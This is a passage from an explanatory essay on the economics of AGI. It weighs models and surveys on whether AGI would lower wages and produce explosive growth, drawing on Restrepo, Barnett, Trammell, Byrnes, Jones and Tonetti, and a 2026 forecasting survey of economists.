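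Average wages are still higher than before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving some workers to a zone without AGI, where they could produce as much as they used to. If that were more than they added to the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible in a market that already uses its resources efficiently. The result is about total wages, so people with particular skills can still earn less. When compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, pay for a skill can drop suddenly as AI takes over the last task that required it.

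The price of compute also settles at the constant A, and output grows at the same rate as compute. If AGI does scientific research too, the growth rate of output is multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With β = 3, if compute grew by 30% a year, output would eventually grow by 40% a year. Output growth becomes explosive only if compute growth does.

But Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. This builds Principle A into the model, since one more unit of compute always adds A to output and the economy never runs out of uses for it. The model leaves out manufacturing, where Principle B operates, so Q doesn't grow faster when chips become cheaper to produce.

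Restrepo and Barnett disagree about wages mainly because they make different assumptions about what people need to work. Barnett's workers need capital and land, and AGIs compete with them for both. In Restrepo's model, compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, so a zone without AGI could carry on as before. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if other resources are scarce, because the zone would have to bid for them against the AGI economy. Even then, combined income from wages and land would rise, which is good for people who own land.

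Trammell's February 2025 post helps reconcile the two. He found that wages reliably fall when AGI is a very close substitute for people and production also runs into decreasing returns, for example because natural resources are limited. Barnett commented that these were almost exactly his own conditions. Trammell thought he might be the more pessimistic of the two, because wages can also fall for a reason unrelated to land, which is that investors may stop funding tools for people. Tractors raised farmers' pay because manufacturers found it profitable to build tractors that farmers could drive. But if robots work alone in one sector and people work with equipment in another, investors move money from equipment to robots as robots become more productive. If a third of the income in the human sector goes to equipment, robots that are four times as productive cut wages in half. Technology that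 helps people would have to improve half as fast as robots to keep wages level.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also challenges Restrepo. It argues that people will remain essential for setting goals, checking AI's work and taking on legal liability, because unchecked AI work would fill the economy with output that only looks useful. This is plausible while AI is unreliable. But checking is also work, and Restrepo assumes that enough compute can do any work, so much of the disagreement is about whether AI will reach that point. Even if it does, a law can still require people to take on liability.

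### Income without high wages

Byrnes later added to his footnote on the ten-cent AGI that people with very low wages could still do well by owning capital, holding political power or receiving donations from AGIs. In the comments, he said the situation would already be far better than he expects if some people owned capital, nobody feared violence or expropriation, and people could still enforce laws in their own interest. Those who owned nothing would then have a good chance of living on charity, a basic income or jobs working for the rich.

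Barnett and colleagues are much more confident. They compare humanity after full automation with the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6% of the country's workforce and receive minimum pensions worth more than $5,700 a month. Migrants do most of the work there, as AIs and robots would. They calculate that if American output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could pay everyone aged 18 or older more than $150,000 a year. They admit that people who own almost nothing might starve, but consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies, where social spending has grown for a century. Most of the world's people live elsewhere, and a government that taxes AI companies at home has no obligation to support people in other countries. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) describes a stronger remedy from Trammell and Patel, who argue that a global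 progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

Some jobs would survive because customers want a human. Computers have been unbeatable at chess for years, but most tournaments are still played between humans. Byrnes accepts that such jobs could exist but does not think they could support humanity alone. If people could only sell things to one another while buying food and other goods from AIs, their money would gradually run out. They would need another source of income, and then it would matter much less whether they had jobs.

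If the owners of capital are human, though, their spending could in principle make human work very valuable. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell considers people who get up to ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most one from goods that need a human, such as concerts. Once they have enough machine-made goods, doubling them adds almost nothing, so they spend nearly all their money on human performers. Trammell doubts this will happen, because AI would keep inventing new things to buy and concerts take time that people could spend on something better. He expects demand for human work to slow the fall in labor's share of income but probably not reverse it. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation amount to less than 0.6% of GDP.

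## Does the argument lead to explosive growth?

Byrnes's step from Principles A and B to explosive growth depends on the owners of AGIs spending their income on more AGIs, rather than only on things like concerts and restaurants. As long as an AGI earns much more than it costs to make, its income can pay for more than its own replacement. In the comments under *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes expected the gap between earnings and cost to last "all the way to Dyson spheres".

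### From profit to growth

An example with invented numbers, which are not Byrnes's, shows how quickly this could add up. Suppose a unit of AGI, meaning some chips and a robot, costs $20,000 and earns $50,000 a year after electricity and other running costs. That is less than $6 an hour for a machine that works day and night, but it returns 250% of the purchase price each year. If the owners continuously spend all of it on new units, and no unit wears out, then

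stock after t years = initial stock × e^(2.5t)

The stock doubles every ln 2 / 2.5 = 0.28 years, or about 3.3 months, and grows 12-fold in a year. Growth in the world economy would speed up slightly later. If AGI starts at 1% of world output and everything else grows by 3% a year, world output grows by 14% in the first year and 122% in the second.

More generally, if owners reinvest everything,

growth rate = earnings per unit / cost per unit − share of units that wear out each year

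For the stock to double every year, this rate has to be at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If a unit costs $20,000 and doesn't wear out, it has to earn about $13,900 a year. If AGIs began to run out of good projects and earned only $10,000 each, Principle A would be weaker and the stock would grow by 65% a year. Growth would slow to the same rate if earnings stayed at $50,000 but scarce chips raised the cost of a unit to $100,000, which would weaken Principle B.

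So AGI has to be worth much more than it costs, and Byrnes gives no figure for the margin. Principle B helps his argument by widening this margin over time. Suppose a unit costs $100,000 and earns $10,000 a year, so that growth starts at about 10% a year. If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of the stock while earnings hold steady, growth passes 100% a year after about 27 years. So growth that starts slowly does become explosive if both principles keep holding. But if a fifth of the units wore out each year, a 10% return would not replace them, and the expansion would never begin.

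### Precedents for fast doubling

Byrnes's post refers readers to an interview that Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, gave to the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. Shulman argued that once AI and robots can do all the work of making more AI and robots, the size of the human population no longer limits how fast the economy can double. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so an equally efficient machine would use about a fifth of a cent's worth of electricity an hour. Living things also show that complicated machinery can copy itself quickly, and Shulman thought doubling times of months were physically possible.

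In his August 2025 post, Byrnes used the example of a cyanobacterium, a microbe that lives on sunlight and common materials and can double in a day. The example is good evidence that self-copying factories can multiply quickly, but weak evidence that they can keep doing so. A year of daily doublings would multiply the population by about 10^110, and real colonies run short of light or nutrients long before that. A microbe also builds itself out of simple molecules, whereas a chip factory needs parts from thousands of specialized suppliers.

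Byrnes's other precedent is humanity, which grew from a few thousand people to eight billion by finding and using new economic opportunities. Its economic growth also sped up. According to *Eureka all day long* (2025), world output grew by an average of 0.1% a year in the 17 centuries before 1700, 0.5% between 1700 and 1820, and 2.8% in the 20th century. That is a 28-fold rise in the growth rate, and going from today's 3% to 100% would take a similar rise, of 33-fold. This makes Principle C look less like a law, although the earlier acceleration took centuries.

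### What could slow it down

One reader of the August post expected electricity, chips and the materials for them to become scarce. Byrnes doubted that this would hold AGI back for long, because people or AGIs would redesign any very profitable product that had one scarce component. He cited brains as proof that sugar, water and oxygen are enough to build a computer of human ability, and said there is plenty of open land for solar cells. The reader replied that a redesign involves many steps that must happen in sequence. Byrnes agreed that growth would not become infinite overnight, but still expected it to be "light-years beyond anything in economic history".

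Byrnes's answer is better on what AGI ultimately needs than on how long the change would take. Nobody yet knows how to make a computer from sugar, and the price of renting chips rose in 2026 even though any firm that found a way around the shortage would have made a fortune.

Delays matter a great deal when growth is this fast. In the example of the $20,000 unit, suppose owners pay for a unit today and receive it T years later. Today's deliveries then depend on the smaller stock of T years ago, and the growth rate g has to satisfy

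g = 2.5 × e^(−gT)

With a delay of one year, the stock grows by about 160% a year instead of growing twelvefold. With a delay of two years, it grows by about 94%, just under the limit in Principle C, even though every unit still returns 250% a year once it is running. For growth far above 100% a year, AGIs would have to build chip factories and power plants much faster than people do.

Research may have a speed limit too. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell said that more engineers can improve an assembly line faster, but even an unlimited number could achieve only so much in five minutes. He added that growth could also be faster, because people are slow to pass on what they know and a single, larger artificial mind might avoid much of that delay. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, found that automating research would raise labor productivity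 by less than 1% by 2030, partly because research also includes physical work. They consider this a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

Many economists put more weight on tasks that resist automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks "weak links", because output can never be much larger than the scarcest essential task allows. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the value in Korinek and colleagues' model. If machines do a share a of all tasks and do x times as much of them as before, output is multiplied by

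1 / (a/x + 1 − a)

If machines do 90% of tasks and do a hundred times as much work, output rises only about ninefold. Even unlimited automated work could not raise it more than tenfold.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that most productivity growth since 1950 came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster than people do. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call heroic. In their model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, the model's growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

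Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reached a very different result with a model called GATE, in which growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The results are closer than they seem. In the formula above, automating 30% of tasks raises output by at most 43%, but if that happened within two years, growth would be about 20% a year. Weak links limit how much output can rise at each level of automation, but growth can still be very fast while automation is advancing quickly.

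Byrnes defines AGI as able to do whatever capable people can, so it leaves no weak links in production. When a reader suggested that people might prepare new places for robots to work in, Byrnes answered that robots can string cables too, and that humans never needed extraterrestrials to prepare places for them. The weak-link argument is therefore mainly a reason to expect slow progress toward AGI. Once AGI exists, the only remaining weak links would be services that customers want from a human.

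Institutions could also hold growth back. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that how quickly AI's effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. AGIs that started their own firms would not have to wait for existing firms to reorganize. But Byrnes assumes the rule of law, so they would still need building permits, grid connections and courts. He pointed out that permits for off-grid solar power are easy to get, but a chip factory needs many other approvals.

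One of Byrnes's readers thought the economy could crash instead of growing explosively. People who lost their salaries would sell shares to pay their mortgages, and the falling market would make others sell too. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists five conditions for explosive growth, including a similar point that somebody has to buy the output and firms have to invest in producing it. The other four are fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on the things AI automates, no cyber incidents that destroy economic value, and much faster technological progress from automated research.

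### Whether GDP would show it

Byrnes warned in the August post that GDP can fail to reflect radical change. He argued that if a new technology is cheap while regulation keeps other things expensive, people may spend so little on the technology that it barely affects GDP. The world could then become unrecognizable month after month without especially high measured growth.

Trammell explained the mechanism in his interview. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. If people spend 2% of their money on goods whose output grows by 300% a year, and the output of everything else grows by 2%, measured growth is only about 8%. New goods start with a small share of spending because few people can afford them. Their share rises as they get cheaper, then shrinks once people have as much as they want, as happened with food. Even after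 full automation, most spending could therefore be on whatever is still fairly hard to make. Trammell thought it would be strange if this kept growth at today's level indefinitely, but plausible that it could do so for a while.

A reader objected that if AGI transformed enough industries to transform the world, real GDP would capture the change. Whether it would depends partly on which principle has more influence on AGI's price. If AGI stays expensive, as Principle A implies, it will take up a large share of spending and its growth will show up in the statistics. If its price collapses, as Principle B implies, that share may shrink.

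Measured growth of 200% a year would therefore refute Principle C, but measured growth of 8% would not show that AGIs had stopped multiplying. Someone could accept A and B, see the number of robots double every few months, and still be right that official growth never exceeded 100%. Byrnes's contradiction is harder to avoid if Principle C refers to physical quantities, such as chips, robots and energy use.

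### What economists and forecasters expect

Explosive growth usually means growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times the historical rate, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*. At 30% a year, the world economy would double every two to three years. Byrnes's threshold is far higher, so a person can predict explosive growth in the usual sense and still accept Principle C.

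The most detailed survey is by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, who collected answers for the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public. They forecast American growth, first with everything considered and then on the assumption of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and operates robots that can help in any home or factory. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average. These are the median forecasts of annual growth for 2045–2049:

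| Group | Everything considered | With rapid AI progress | Median 10th to 90th percentile, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Top forecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Even the AI experts' median is far below 30%, although some of them forecast growth well above 10%. The economists most often explained their low numbers by pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and limits on energy, chips and data center construction. Most of the economists contacted did not take part. Those who did were younger and more often European than the rest, so the researchers reweighted the responses to correct for this.

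Two surveys from October 2026 found similar caution. In newer work by the institute, roughly four in five people in every group predicted that life in late 2030 would closely resemble life in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). 冷眸's *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (2026) reported that 54% of 94 economists surveyed by the Financial Times expected AI to bring significant growth to many or nearly all G20 economies over the next decade. A significant gain could still be a fraction of a percentage point a year.

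Korinek and colleagues' model gives higher numbers because it calculates the effects of fast automation without estimating how likely that automation is. The model assumes no rapid progress in robotics. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

Some people at AI companies expect faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advised people to prepare for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which they interpret as growth of 100% a year. Moll and Imas themselves consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They have bet that American output per person will not grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the bet's odds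 as four to one against such growth, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Trammell thought growth ten times today's rate was more likely than not over 50 years, and gave roughly even odds to anything much faster.

World output grows by about 3% a year, far below these rates. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. His estimate mostly reflects spending on buildings and equipment, much of it imported, so it is poor evidence of what AGIs would earn.

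### Do economists try to hold all three?

Byrnes wrote in the trilemma post that people, "including professional economists", try to believe all three principles and contradict themselves. Karger and colleagues' survey partly tests this claim. Economists who assumed very capable AI still forecast growth of 3.5%, so they kept Principle C. Their comments about scarce chips and energy suggest that they expected Principle B to work slowly, which is a consistent position. But delays explain their forecasts for the late 2040s less well, because the AI in the scenario would have arrived more than 15 years earlier. The survey had no questions about whether AI would keep getting cheaper or run out of useful work, so it cannot show how many of the economists held all three principles.

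Economists who model full automation usually do say what must be given up. Moll and Imas write that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits, and that a textbook model produces explosive growth with ordinary-looking numbers. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which growth can explode if AI automates both production and research. In Restrepo's model, output grows with compute, without a singularity. Trammell and Korinek note that many economists have taken full automation seriously since at least 1960, when Herbert Simon predicted that AI would soon replace all human labor. In 2023 the economist Matt Clancy debated explosive growth with Besiroglu in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, assuming AI that could do most or all human tasks, including running companies. Clancy doubted the models. AEI's *Transformative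 growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* quotes his point that ten years of 20% growth would compress about 90 years of progress into a decade, which is far outside the experience that economists built their models on.

In replies to readers in August 2025, Byrnes made a narrower complaint, which he said was about economists' habits of thought more than their formal models. In his view, many economists are so sure that certain things never happen in real economies that they treat AGI as absurd because it would make them happen. Those economists avoid the trilemma by rejecting AGI. One of his examples was a paper by Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Byrnes objected that Acemoglu assumed, without discussion, that no new kind of AI would go far beyond today's language models in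 that time.

Another economist besides Growiec agreed with Byrnes, writing that the economists around them understood the possible consequences of AGI less well than people picked at random, and that the profession was "brainwashed" into expecting capital to create more productive jobs. A different reader found the post "unnecessarily uncharitable". This reader said that most academics doubt superintelligence will arrive within about a decade, and that a growing number of economists study the possibility, with a summer course for graduate students at Stanford. Byrnes admitted that he had overdone the sarcasm and would now write "worse" instead of "dumber". But he did not think the expected arrival date explained the disagreement, since people routinely discuss what climate change will do by 2050 or 2100.

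The survey supports him. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they expected the same AI to have different economic effects, and much less because they disagreed about what AI would be developed. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stayed far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground. But Karger and colleagues also found that views varied more among economists, and among AI experts, than they differed on average between the two groups, so training in economics cannot explain most of the disagreement.
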